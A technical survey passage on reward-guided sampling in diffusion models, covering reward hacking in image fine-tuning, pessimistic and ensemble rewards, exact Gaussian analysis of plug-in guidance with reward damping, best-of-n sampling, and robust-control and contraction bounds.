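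One possible explanation comes from the tilted distribution, where this penalty has weight $1/\lambda$. The average reward rises with $\lambda$, so two tilted distributions with the same average reward have the same $\lambda$ and the same proportion of flawed images. A stronger penalty means a smaller $\lambda$, which reduces reward hacking only by also reducing the average reward.

Adding a different reward helped more. When Liang and colleagues trained only for GenEval, the images often had the right objects but bare backgrounds. Adding the preference model HPSv2.1 gave richer scenes. In a related run on SD3.5 Medium with CLIP as a third reward, the GenEval score was 0.924, compared with 0.976 when training for GenEval alone. Using several rewards delayed hacking and made it milder, but shortcuts could still become dominant if training continued long enough, so Liang and colleagues recommend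 stopping early.

The critic is a value network that predicts the final reward from a noisy image. It starts as a copy of the diffusion model and is trained on the noisy states that the generator produces during training. Earlier critics scored predicted clean images, which are blurry at early steps and unlike the images those critics were trained on. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the new critic reached an HPSv2.1 score of 0.391, compared with 0.332 to 0.361 for critics adapted from three image-scoring models.

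They then used the trained critic's gradient to guide sampling from the fine-tuned models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a single guided image scored higher than the best of several unguided ones. On SD3.5 Medium, it scored between a single unguided image and the best of several. Selecting the best of several guided images scored highest on both models. The critic learned to predict the same reward that was used to score the images, so these results don't show whether guidance also increased reward hacking.

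### Pessimistic rewards and ensembles

A reward model might know where it is unreliable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of a sample as a random variable $R(x)$ and derive a pessimistic effective reward. Imagine an opponent who may make the reward distribution worse but pays $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence for each change. The worst case is

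$$\tilde r(x) = -\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda R(x)}\big].$$

This is the formula for the value function with two signs reversed. $\tilde r$ is an average over possible rewards that puts more weight on the low ones, while the value function averages over possible finished samples and puts more weight on those with high reward. If $R(x)$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, then $\tilde r=\mu-\lambda s^2/2$. Hahami and colleagues derive this for training language models and report no experiments. Their training objective has the same form as the one that gives the tilted distribution, so the formula should also apply to guidance.

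In the table's example, suppose the reward of images with the artifact has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the other rewards are certain. At $\lambda=5$ the artifact's effective reward is $-0.5$, and its share falls from 23% to about one in a million. This works only if the model is uncertain about the images with the artifact. Reward models usually output a single score with no uncertainty, so people often use an ensemble of models instead.

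Suppose eight of ten models give an image a reward of 2 and two give it $-1$. At $\lambda=5$ the effective reward is $-0.68$, which is well below the mean of 1.4 and close to the lowest score. The Gaussian formula gives $-2.2$, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, because they have too few models to reliably estimate more than the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five models.

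Guidance uses the gradient of $\tilde r$, which is an average of the models' gradients with weights proportional to $e^{-\lambda R_i}$. In the example, the sampler would almost exclusively follow the gradients of the two models that give low scores. Pessimism therefore relies on these models' gradients being right, as well as their scores.

An ensemble offers no protection against an error that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the error of model $j$ as $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all models and the $u_j$ are independent. For $J$ models,

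$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Averaging the models' scores shrinks only their individual errors, and disagreement between the models measures only those errors. No analysis of the scores alone can determine the shared error $c$, because adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If all the models score the artifact at 2, then $\tilde r=2$ and the artifact's share at $\lambda=5$ stays at 23%.

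A stronger search exploits the remaining error more. If the error of the mean has variance $v$ and Gaussian or lighter tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that choosing the best of $K$ candidates overstates quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. For guidance, a standard inequality similarly limits the average reward error to at most $\sqrt{2vD}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence from the base model. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this bound is 0.2 at $D=2$ and 1 at $D=50$.

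Their experiments use language models. In one test, averaging four reward models reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. In another, five models scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Compared with single models, averaging all five reduced the overstatement by 0.107 and raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement or using more elaborate weights did not clearly improve on the plain mean in correct choices. The test had little power to detect such an improvement, because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

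In image guidance, the reward model that guides sampling and the measure used to evaluate the images are also likely to share errors. HPSv2 and PickScore both build on CLIP, so a rise in PickScore under HPSv2 guidance is weaker evidence of better images than a rise in a measure with a different origin, such as GenEval.

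## Gaussian data with a quadratic reward: the accumulated error worked out exactly

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate exactly how a wrong value gradient changes the finished samples when the data are Gaussian, the reward is quadratic and there is no other source of error.

### One sample in place of an average

The data have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction (without a subscript, $\sigma$ refers to the data and not to the noise schedule $\sigma_t$). The reward $r(x)=-\|x-a\|^2$ has its peak at $a$. The sampler is the guided ODE with the memoryless schedule. The posterior over clean samples is then Gaussian too, with mean $\hat x_1$ and variance

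$$\sigma^2_{1|t}=\frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2\sigma^2},$$

which falls from $\sigma^2$ at $t=0$ to zero at $t=1$.

The plug-in estimate draws $k$ finished samples from this posterior and replaces $h_t$ with the average $\hat h=\frac1k\sum_i e^{\lambda r(X^{(i)})}$. At every step, the sampler draws new samples and follows the gradient of $\log\hat h$, which accounts for how each sample would move if the noisy state moved.

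The random part of this estimate averages out. In a run of $N$ steps, each step adds its random error multiplied by $1/N$, and independent errors partly cancel, so their sum shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The bias accumulates without cancelling, however short the steps are. Dandapanthula and Boffi use Grönwall's inequality to prove that the sampler converges to an ODE driven by the average estimate.

With $k=1$, the logarithm undoes the exponential and $\log\hat h=\lambda r(X^{(1)})$. The average estimate is therefore $\lambda$ times the gradient of the expected reward, which is correct only for small $\lambda$. Exact guidance needs the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda r}$. For a Gaussian posterior this is $-\lambda\|\hat x_1-a\|^2/(1+2\lambda\sigma^2_{1|t})$ plus a constant, so the two gradients are

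$$\text{exact: }\;\frac{-2\lambda\,D_t\,(\hat x_1-a)}{1+2\lambda\sigma^2_{1|t}},\qquad \text{one sample: }\;-2\lambda\,D_t\,(\hat x_1-a),$$

where $D_t$ is the Jacobian of $\hat x_1$, here a single number. The one-sample gradient has the right direction but is too long by a factor of $1+2\lambda\sigma^2_{1|t}$. For $\lambda=\sigma^2=1$ this factor is 3 at the start, 2 at $t=0.5$ and 1.02 at $t=0.9$. DPS gives the same gradient in this case, so the results below for the mean and variance apply to it as well.

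### The error in the finished samples

To add up the excess, let $\alpha=\lambda\sigma^2$ and let $p=1-\sigma^2_{1|t}/\sigma^2$ be the share of the data variance that the noisy state already determines. It rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. Compared with the base flow, exact guidance pulls neighbouring paths together at a rate of $\alpha/(1+2\alpha(1-p))$ per unit of $p$, and one-sample guidance at a rate of $\alpha$. Over the whole run these rates add up to $\frac12\ln(1+2\alpha)$ and $\alpha$. Distances shrink by the exponential of the total and variances by its square:

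$$\text{exact variance: }\;\frac{\sigma^2}{1+2\alpha},\qquad \text{one-sample variance: }\;\sigma^2e^{-2\alpha}.$$

The mean moves from $\mu$ towards the peak $a$. The fraction of the distance it covers is

$$\text{exact: }\;\frac{2\alpha}{1+2\alpha},\qquad \text{one sample: }\;\sqrt{\pi\alpha}\;e^{-\alpha}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt\alpha),$$

where $\mathrm{erfi}(z)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{s^2}ds$.

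| $\alpha$ | Mean, exact | Mean, one sample | Variance factor, exact | Variance factor, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.143 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.048 | 0.000000002 |

Above $\alpha\approx0.85$ the mean overshoots the peak, by at most 28% of the distance. This happens because guidance pulls the posterior mean towards $a$, and early in sampling the posterior mean responds only weakly to the state. If guidance stopped at $p=0.25$ with the posterior mean at $a$, the state would end twice as far from $\mu$ as $a$ is.

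One of Dandapanthula and Boffi's examples has two-dimensional data with variance 0.5, a peak 2.5 units from the mean and $\lambda=3$. By the formulas above, the average reward is $-7.25$ without guidance, $-0.64$ with exact guidance and $-0.38$ with one sample. However, the KL divergence from the base distribution is 11.5 with one sample, compared with 4.2 with exact guidance. Exact guidance with $\lambda=4.6$ would reach the same average reward as one sample with a divergence of only 5.1.

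The same error does much less harm in the stochastic sampler. Solving the guided SDE with the one-sample gradient gives a mean fraction of $1-e^{-2\alpha}$ and a variance factor of $(1-e^{-4\alpha})/(4\alpha)$. The mean never overshoots, and the variance never falls below half its correct value. Fresh noise keeps restoring some of the spread, so at $\alpha=3$ the variance factor is 0.083, compared with 0.0025 in the deterministic sampler.

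In *Steepest Guidance*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) deliberately guide a stochastic sampler with the gradient of the expected reward, which is the best push at the current moment if no guidance follows. They prove that this raises the average reward by exactly $2/\lambda$ times the path KL from the base model. The objective $J$ therefore rises by half the reward gain, so in continuous time this gradient cannot do worse on $J$ than no guidance, although the samples do not follow the tilted distribution.

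Initial value function bias can partly cancel the error from one-sample guidance. This bias arises when the schedule is not memoryless, and Dandapanthula and Boffi show that it moves the mean too little and leaves the variance too large. If the starting noise and the finished sample have a correlation of 0.5 and $\alpha=1$, one-sample guidance moves the mean 0.675 of the way, close to the correct 0.667. The variance factor is 0.22, still below the correct 0.33.

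### Why more samples help so little

With $k$ samples, the estimate replaces $\hat x_1$ in the one-sample formula with a weighted average of the samples, where each weight is proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. The result is exact if this average equals the mean of the reweighted posterior. In the two-dimensional example, that mean is initially 2.65 standard deviations from $\hat x_1$. The furthest of eight draws in that direction is on average 1.4 standard deviations out, and the furthest of 100 is 2.5. A weighted average cannot lie beyond the furthest sample, so even 100 samples are too few.

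The expected maximum of $k$ standard Gaussian draws is at most $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. Dandapanthula and Boffi use this bound to prove that using $k$ draws per step instead of one changes the distribution of finished samples by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$ in $W_\infty$. This metric is the largest distance any probability mass moves under the transport plan that makes that distance as small as possible.

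Moss and colleagues find a bias of order $1/k$ for a similar estimate, which looks far more favourable. Both results can hold, because the $1/k$ rate describes a fixed state once there are enough samples to reach the region that matters. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the square of the distance to that region, measured in standard deviations.

### Choosing between separate groups

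Plug-in guidance can also fail to move samples to a better group, or mode, of the data. Dandapanthula and Boffi use an equal mixture of two Gaussians at $-5$ and $5$, each with standard deviation 1. The reward is 1 on the positive side and 0 on the negative side, and $\lambda=5$. The tilted distribution puts 99.3% of its mass on the positive side. But the reward is flat except at the jump, so its gradient is zero at every sample and plug-in guidance has no effect for any finite $k$. The probability of the better mode stays at ½, and the measured share of samples in that mode was 0.502.

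Best-of-$n$ sampling runs the sampler $n$ times and keeps the result with the highest reward. Here it fails only if every run ends on the wrong side, so it succeeds with probability $1-2^{-n}$. In 1,000 trials, the success rates were 0.740 for $n=2$, 0.931 for $n=4$ and 0.996 for $n=8$, close to the predicted 0.750, 0.938 and 0.996.

A step reward is an extreme case, but smooth rewards cause related problems. The derivative of a sample mostly measures how it would move within its own mode. Only rare samples near the boundary between modes have derivatives that capture how a small push could change the mode, and those derivatives are huge. In tests with a smooth reward centred at 3, plug-in guidance did send more paths to the positive mode. *Improving Diffusion Inverse Problem Solving with Decoupled Noise Annealing* (2024) had already reported a similar failure for DPS. In its two-dimensional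 test, the target had one mode, but the DPS samples ended in two with both the deterministic and the stochastic sampler.

An estimate that does not differentiate the reward can handle the jump. Takakura and colleagues multiply each sample's reward by the gradient of its log posterior probability, as in the covariance identity for the expected reward. On a similar mixture with a step reward, their sampler reached the right mode but got the shape of the distribution wrong. A regularised version, with extra noise and an extra pull towards the base distribution, came close to the tilted distribution. For Gaussian data and a linear reward, however, differentiating the reward works better, because the plug-in estimate has no bias, while estimating exact guidance from rewards and log-probability gradients gives a large bias.

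Best-of-$n$ does not target the tilted distribution either, unless $n$ is chosen to suit $\lambda$. If the rewards of two equally likely modes differ by $R$, matching the tilted probabilities takes $n=\log_2(1+e^{\lambda R})$ runs, or about seven for $\lambda R=5$. More runs produce the better mode too often. If only one base sample in 1,000 lies in the better mode and $\lambda R=10$, the tilted distribution gives that mode 96% of the mass, and best-of-$n$ needs about 3,100 runs to match it.

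Image generators often produce enough good images for this method to work well. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* scored FLUX.1-dev images with a combination of four reward models. Choosing the best of 32 images raised the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.75, matching two versions of the paper's own method, FMTT.

### Reward damping

Since the one-sample gradient is too long by a known factor, dividing by that factor corrects it. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace the constant guidance strength with

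$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda\sigma^2_{1|t}}.$$

This reward damping starts at $\lambda/(1+2\alpha)$ and rises to $\lambda$ as the posterior narrows. It recovers exact guidance for Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions, without extra computation.

Lowering $\lambda$ cannot do the same, because the excess changes during sampling. At $\alpha=3$, reducing $\lambda$ to about a third of its value gives one-sample guidance the correct final variance, but the mean still moves 1.06 times the distance to the peak instead of the correct 0.86. Lowering $\lambda$ further to correct the mean leaves the variance too large.

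Methods for reconstructing data from noisy measurements use a related correction. If the measurement noise has variance $s^2$, the reward is $-\|y-Ax\|^2/(2s^2)$, where $y$ is the measurement and $A$ the measuring process. For a direct measurement, damping amounts to adding the posterior variance to $s^2$. *Enhancing Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems with Covariance-Aware Posterior Sampling* (2024) tested two methods that account for the posterior covariance, CA-DPS and the older ΠGDM, on eight-dimensional Gaussian mixtures with one measurement. At $s=0.01$, their average distances to the true posterior were 1.6 and 1.5, compared with 5.7 for DPS. At $s=1$, where guidance is weak, all three distances were between 0.8 and 0.9.

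### The checkerboard experiment

The checkerboard test has many separate modes and a known answer. Dandapanthula and Boffi trained a small network on points spread evenly over 18 squares and guided it with $\lambda=10$ towards a smooth, bell-shaped reward with a maximum of 1. They drew 5,000 samples per method, using 200 Heun steps. For comparison, they drew exact samples from the tilted distribution by rejection sampling, which draws data points and keeps each with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. The spread in the table is the sum of the variances of the two coordinates.

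| Method | Mean reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilted distribution | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Plug-in, $k=1$ | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Plug-in, $k=8$ | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Plug-in guidance makes the spread about four times too large here, whereas it makes the spread too small on a single Gaussian, because too many samples stay in distant squares. Using eight samples per step helps only a little. Choosing the best of four overcorrects, and adding damping brings the result back near the target. Choosing the best of two without damping comes almost as close, so the table is stronger evidence for best-of-$n$ than for damping. The distributions may still differ even when these two numbers agree.

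### Pictures and measurements from FLUX.1

For images, Dandapanthula and Boffi guided FLUX.1-dev at 512 by 512 pixels. A separate network, a Diamond map, supplied the posterior samples. The rewards were brightness in one part of the image, blueness, and the score from the preference model ImageReward. They generated four images per setting and compared them by eye.

Undamped guidance removed a welder from a scene to brighten the chosen region and washed out a fox's orange fur to make the image bluer. With damping, the welder stayed and the fox remained orange while its sweater and the background turned blue. The researchers judged that damping limited reward hacking at least as well as using eight samples per step, with an eighth of the computation. They did not measure realism in these comparisons.

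The settings make it difficult to credit the damping formula itself for the better results. The sampler rescales every gradient to length 1, which already removes the excess length found in the Gaussian case, and it applies guidance in only five steps, starting near the beginning of the run. The user also tunes the width $\sigma$ in the formula. At the usual values of $\lambda=100$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the damped strength stays between 33 and 34 until $t=0.5$, so it is almost constant in the early steps. For a picture of a market, the better result cannot come from weaker guidance, because the damped strength was never below 66, while the undamped run used 50.

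They did measure results for a test where the image had to show a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B supplied the reward, based on its probability that the sign was clearly readable. The table gives the average probability, estimated from 20 images per method.

| Method | Single image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
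| Plug-in, $k=1$ | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Plug-in, $k=8$ | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Plug-in with damping | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

One-sample guidance lowered the probability it should have raised. Damping prevented this, but its advantage over no guidance is within the uncertainty of about 0.07 for single unguided images. Selecting the best of 16 unguided images helped more than generating a single image with any form of guidance. The run with $k=8$ also used half the guidance strength of the run with $k=1$, so the difference between them does not isolate the effect of more samples.

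### How far the Gaussian result carries

The result depends on the curvature of the reward. A linear reward creates no plug-in bias for Gaussian data, so damping would make guidance too weak. Where the curvature is positive, the one-sample gradient is too short, and damping would make the error worse. Blueness and regional brightness are linear in the pixel values, so under the theorem they would create no bias if the pixels were Gaussian. Any bias in the FLUX experiments must therefore come from the complicated distribution of images or from the decoder that turns the model's compressed output into pixels.

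A single damping schedule also cannot suit every direction when the data's variance differs between them. With $\lambda=1$, the initial guidance must be divided by 3 in a direction with variance 1, but by only 1.02 in a direction with variance 0.01. The exact correction multiplies the gradient by $(I+2\lambda\Sigma_{1|t})^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_{1|t}$ is the posterior covariance. Estimating this covariance for images takes a lot of computation.

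In small tests on Gaussian mixtures, damping still restored much of the lost spread when the components had correlated coordinates, unequal weights or off-centre positions. When the reward had two peaks, damping only partly corrected the excessive concentration. Damping does not fix the flow-map guidance of Huang and colleagues, whose error is not a single factor even for this Gaussian.

No efficient method is likely to sample the tilted distribution exactly for arbitrary data, even when the reward is quadratic. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) notes that this task is computationally intractable without further assumptions. It remains intractable even with a perfect base model, which gives the exact scores of the noisy data distributions.

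## What robust control theory can bound

Robust control is the engineering study of controllers whose model of the system is slightly wrong. A guided sampler can be described in these terms, with the noisy sample as the state, guidance as the control, and the value-gradient error $e$ as a disturbance that adds $\lambda\,\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top e$ to the drift.

### A test case with a known answer

We can compare the bounds from robust control theory with the actual damage from value function errors in a simple sampler. It has one coordinate, starts at $x=0$, and has base drift $2x$ and noise level $\sigma_t=1$. With reward $r(x)=-x^2$ and $\lambda=2$, the value function is $V_t(x)=-x^2-(1-t)$, so exact guidance adds $-4x$ to the drift, changing it from $2x$ to $-2x$. This reduces the variance of the finished samples from 13.4 to 0.245, which matches the variance of the tilted distribution.

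Now suppose that the learned gradient is too large by $e=0.1$ at every state and time. The drift becomes $-2x+0.2$. If the exact and the actual sampler receive the same noise, the gap $z$ between them follows $\dot z=-2z+0.2$, which gives

$$z_1 = 0.1\,(1-e^{-2}) \approx 0.086 .$$

The spread stays the same. The average reward falls by 0.0075, the path KL is 0.02, and the objective $J$ falls by 0.010. This example and its numbers are a new calculation and do not come from the papers cited below.

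### Building doubt about the gradient into the controller

Qi (2025), in *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty*, studies a controller that does not trust its own value gradient. The controller minimises a cost, so let $W(x)$ be the lowest expected future cost from state $x$, with running cost $L$, drift $f$, control $u$ and discount rate $k$. An imaginary opponent makes things worse in two ways. It pushes the state by $\sigma h$, at a price of $\|h\|^2/(2\eta)$, and it changes the gradient by any vector $\delta$ no longer than $\varepsilon$:

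$$kW = \min_u\max_{h,\;\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big\{L + (\nabla W+\delta)^\top(f+\sigma h) - \frac{\|h\|^2}{2\eta} + \tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma\sigma^\top\nabla^2W\big)\Big\}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the standard Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman–Isaacs equation of robust control. The opponent's best push is $h=\eta\,\sigma^\top(\nabla W+\delta)$. For small $\varepsilon$, its best choice of $\delta$ points along the resulting drift and adds a cost of about

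$$\varepsilon\,\big\|f+\eta\,\sigma\sigma^\top\nabla W\big\|.$$

The classical solution for linear systems no longer works with this extra cost. If the drift is $Ax+Bu$ and the running cost is quadratic, $W$ is normally quadratic too, and the best control is proportional to the state. But with a quadratic $W$, the new term is $\varepsilon\|Mx\|$, where $Mx$ is the drift under the classical control and the opponent's push. In one dimension this is a multiple of $|x|$, which has a kink at zero that the other terms cannot cancel because they are all quadratic.

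Qi therefore expands the solution as $W=W_0+\varepsilon W_1+\varepsilon^2W_2+\dots$, where $W_0$ is the classical quadratic. The first correction solves a linear equation,

$$kW_1 = \nabla W_1^\top Mx+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma\sigma^\top\nabla^2W_1\big)+\|Mx\|,$$

and equals the expected discounted total of $\|MZ_t\|$ along a path that starts at $x$ and follows $dZ_t=MZ_t\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t$. Doubt about the gradient thus costs most where the state moves fastest.

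Qi concludes that the controller should push harder far from the target, but the formula behind this conclusion omits the derivative of the new cost with respect to the control. Including that derivative reverses the result in one dimension. While the control is moving the state back toward the target, the opponent reduces the apparent benefit of each unit of movement by $\varepsilon$, so the best control is slightly weaker than the classical one.

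Solving the equation gives a more cautious controller, not a bound on the loss from using a given learned gradient. In the test case with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and without the opponent's push $h$, the expected cost rises by 0.068 to first order, while the actual loss in $J$ is 0.010. But 0.068 is not an upper bound on any real loss, because $\delta$ changes only the controller's calculation, not the sample's path. Far from zero, the cautious controller weakens the guidance by $0.2\,e^{-2(1-t)}$, which rises from 0.03 at the start to 0.2 at the end.

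Solving the equation for images is infeasible. Qi notes that a grid becomes impractical beyond three or four dimensions. The proof that a unique solution exists also requires noise in every direction, so it doesn't cover deterministic samplers. If $\varepsilon$ limits each coordinate separately instead of the whole vector, the extra cost can be $\sqrt d$ times as large, or 128 times for an image with 16,384 coordinates.

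For larger problems, Qi adds the same kind of penalty to TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning method. On a pendulum swing-up benchmark, training was more stable over ten random seeds than with plain TD3, although average performance fell slightly faster when noise disturbed the actions. These results are weak evidence about gradient errors because, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the critic's gradient enters the penalty with a factor of only 0.001. Unless that gradient is very large, the penalty mainly discourages fast movement.

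### Controllers designed for a slightly wrong model

Pradhan and Yüksel (2022), in *Robustness of Stochastic Optimal Control to Approximate Diffusion Models*, study a sequence of models whose drift, noise and costs converge to the true ones. They prove that when the best controller for each model is applied to the true system, its excess cost over the true system's best controller tends to zero. The result covers costs over a finite period, discounted costs, long-run average costs, and costs up to the time when the state leaves a region.

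Guidance has an error in the value function instead of the model, but we can translate one into the other. Insert a learned value function $\hat V_t$ into the equation that the true one satisfies, and call the mismatch $\ell$:

$$\ell = -\Big(\partial_t\hat V_t+\tilde b_t\cdot\nabla\hat V_t+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top\nabla^2\hat V_t\big)+\tfrac\lambda2\|\sigma_t^\top\nabla\hat V_t\|^2\Big),$$

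where $\tilde b_t$ is the drift of the base SDE. Then $\hat V_t$ is the exact value function of a slightly different problem, in which the sampler also earns the reward $\ell$ along the way and receives $\hat V_1$ at the end. In the test case, the faulty guidance is exactly right for a running reward of $0.2x-0.01$ and a final reward of $-x^2+0.1x$. As the error shrinks, both approach the true rewards.

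The theorem does not cover the earlier ripple of $\sin(nx)/n$. The ripple's second derivative adds a term of size $n/2$ to $\ell$ when $\sigma_t=1$, so the modified problem differs more from the true one as $n$ grows. Pradhan and Yüksel cite related earlier work in which optimal controls are often unstable when the model changes slightly and, in one example, the performance loss behaves abnormally even though the value functions converge.

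The theorems show that the loss vanishes but not how fast, so they give no number for any particular model. Pradhan and Rathia (2025), in *Robustness of Stochastic Optimal Control for Controlled Regime-Switching Diffusions with Incorrect Models*, extend them to systems that also jump between a finite number of regimes, such as different market conditions. They also show that when the approximate and true models are close enough, a controller within $\epsilon$ of the best cost in the approximate model is within $3\epsilon$ of the best in the true one. One $\epsilon$ comes from the controller, and the other two come from moving between the two models. The result doesn't include a formula for how close the models must be.

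The assumptions also exclude common samplers. Both papers require noise in every direction, and their finite-horizon theorems assume bounded drifts and costs. The test case violates the boundedness assumption because $2x$ and $x^2$ are unbounded. Image rewards are usually bounded, but the memoryless schedule still violates the conditions at both endpoints.

The path-KL identity is more informative, because it gives the exact loss in $J$, which is $e^2$ in the test case.

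### Contraction in place of exponential growth

Contraction theory gives a numerical bound on how far a disturbance can move a path. If all nearby trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least $c$ and the disturbance pushes the state at a speed of at most $D$, the earlier bound with the one-sided Lipschitz constant implies that the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed paths never exceeds $D/c$. In the test case, the bound $\frac Dc(1-e^{-c})$ is 0.086, which equals the true shift. Grönwall's inequality with the ordinary Lipschitz constant of 2 gives a bound of 0.64.

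Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, review a more general version in which the measure of distance can depend on position and time. A matrix $M(x,t)$ with eigenvalues between $\underline m$ and $\overline m$ defines the length of a small displacement $v$ as $\sqrt{v^\top Mv}$. If trajectories contract in this distance and start at the same point, then

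$$\|\text{gap at time } t\| \le \frac{D}{c}\,\sqrt{\frac{\overline m}{\underline m}}\;\big(1-e^{-ct}\big).$$

The extra factor comes from converting back to ordinary distance. Consider the flow $\dot x=-x+10y,\ \dot y=-y$. In ordinary distance, some trajectories initially separate at a rate of 4, although all of them eventually converge. If we weight distances in $y$ by 10, the flow contracts everywhere at a rate of 0.5. The conversion factor is 10, so the bound is $10D/0.5=20D$ for any length of time. A constant push of size $D$ on $y$ alone eventually moves the state by about $10D$.

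The bound also implies that the system is input-to-state stable, meaning that a bounded disturbance causes a bounded deviation, which fades once the disturbance stops. Tsukamoto and colleagues give a discrete-time version too. If each step multiplies distances by $q<1$ and adds an error of at most $D_{\text{step}}$, the gap stays below $D_{\text{step}}/(1-q)$. For 28 Euler steps in the test case, the final gap is 0.087, almost the same as in continuous time.

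### Why a flow to separate modes cannot contract everywhere

A deterministic flow that always contracts maps the starting noise to finished samples without increasing any distance. Such a map is called 1-Lipschitz, and it cannot split a Gaussian into well-separated groups. Suppose the finished samples include a share $p_A$ in one region and $p_B$ in another, and the two regions are a distance $G$ apart. The starting points that lead to them must then also be at least $G$ apart. But a Gaussian has no large empty gaps. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, two sets with these probabilities can be separated by at most

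$$-\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B),$$

in any number of dimensions, where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

In the earlier mixture of two Gaussians centred at $-5$ and $5$, about 49.93% of the samples lie below $-2$ and the same share lie above $2$, so these two regions are 4 apart. The corresponding sets in the noise are at most 0.0034 apart. Every deterministic sampler for this distribution must therefore stretch some distances by a factor of about 1,200 or more. If guidance moves 99.3% of the samples to one mode, the minimum stretch factor falls to about 60. A different distance measure does not help, because the conversion factor $\sqrt{\overline m/\underline m}$ must then be at least as large.

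*Continuous-Time Stochastic Contraction Induced by Common White Noise* (Koo, Lee and Shim, 2026) compares two trajectories that receive the same random noise. The fresh noise in the samplers described here does not depend on the state, so it cannot produce contraction in any ordinary norm unless the flow already contracts without it.

Noise can produce contraction in a distance that depends on position. Koo and colleagues study the equation $dx=(x-x^3)\,dt+dB_t$, whose drift pulls states towards $-1$ or $1$. Without noise, trajectories on opposite sides of zero never meet. Shared noise eventually carries both to the same side, where they come together. If the distance gives movements near $x=0$ up to 3.5 times as much weight, the expected weighted gap shrinks at a rate of at least 0.25. If one trajectory has a constant drift error $D$, the average unweighted gap eventually stays below $3.5D/0.25=14D$.

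This synchronisation can take a long time. For starting points 1.15 apart, the formula guarantees a gap below 0.1 with 95% probability only after about 27 units of time, whereas a sampler with noise of size 1 runs for one unit. The bound also applies to the average, so individual samples can still end in the wrong mode. The isoperimetric inequality applies to the noise along the path as well, so for some runs a tiny disturbance will always be enough to change the mode.

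### Training a robot policy to contract

Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026), in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, try to make diffusion models for robots contractive, so that small score and solver errors shrink as a deterministic sampler turns noise into an action. During training, they compute the Jacobian $J$ of the noise-predicting network with respect to the noisy action and take its symmetric part, $J_{\text{sym}}=\frac12(J+J^\top)$. They then penalize either the largest eigenvalue of $J_{\text{sym}}$ or the size of all the entries of $J_{\text{sym}}+0.1\,I$. The experiments use the second penalty, which takes less compute.

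The method improved results on average. In offline reinforcement learning on the D4RL benchmark, its mean score over 14 datasets was 65.7, compared with 61.2 for EDP, which it extends and which was the best of the alternatives. When learning from demonstrations on Robomimic, the average success rate rose from 88% to 90% with one network architecture. With another, it was 78%, against 64% for the method it extends and 76% for the standard diffusion policy. The advantage was larger with only 10% of the training data. The version that extends EDP took about 14% longer to train.

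These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because Abyaneh and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for performance on each task. The best weights ranged from 0.001 to 100. They also warn that too strong a penalty can merge distinct actions into one, which is consistent with the isoperimetric argument. One option is to apply the penalty only in the later denoising steps, after the sampler has chosen between the actions.

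It is also unclear whether the gains come from contraction. The condition in the main theorem makes trajectories approach each other as the equation runs from data to noise. The sampler runs the equation from noise to data, so the same condition moves them apart. When the data are concentrated at a single point, sampling pulls all trajectories together, yet the condition fails. The penalty used in the experiments keeps the symmetric part of the network's derivatives small, so it may work mainly by making the network smoother. That could explain why it helps most when data are scarce. The study does not test value guidance or image generators.

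### Worst-case gains

In H-infinity control, a system's gain is the largest possible ratio of the size of its response to the size of the disturbance. The size of a signal is the square root of the integral of its squared magnitude over time. Tsukamoto and colleagues review results showing that a system that contracts at rate $c$ in Euclidean distance has a gain of at most $1/c$.

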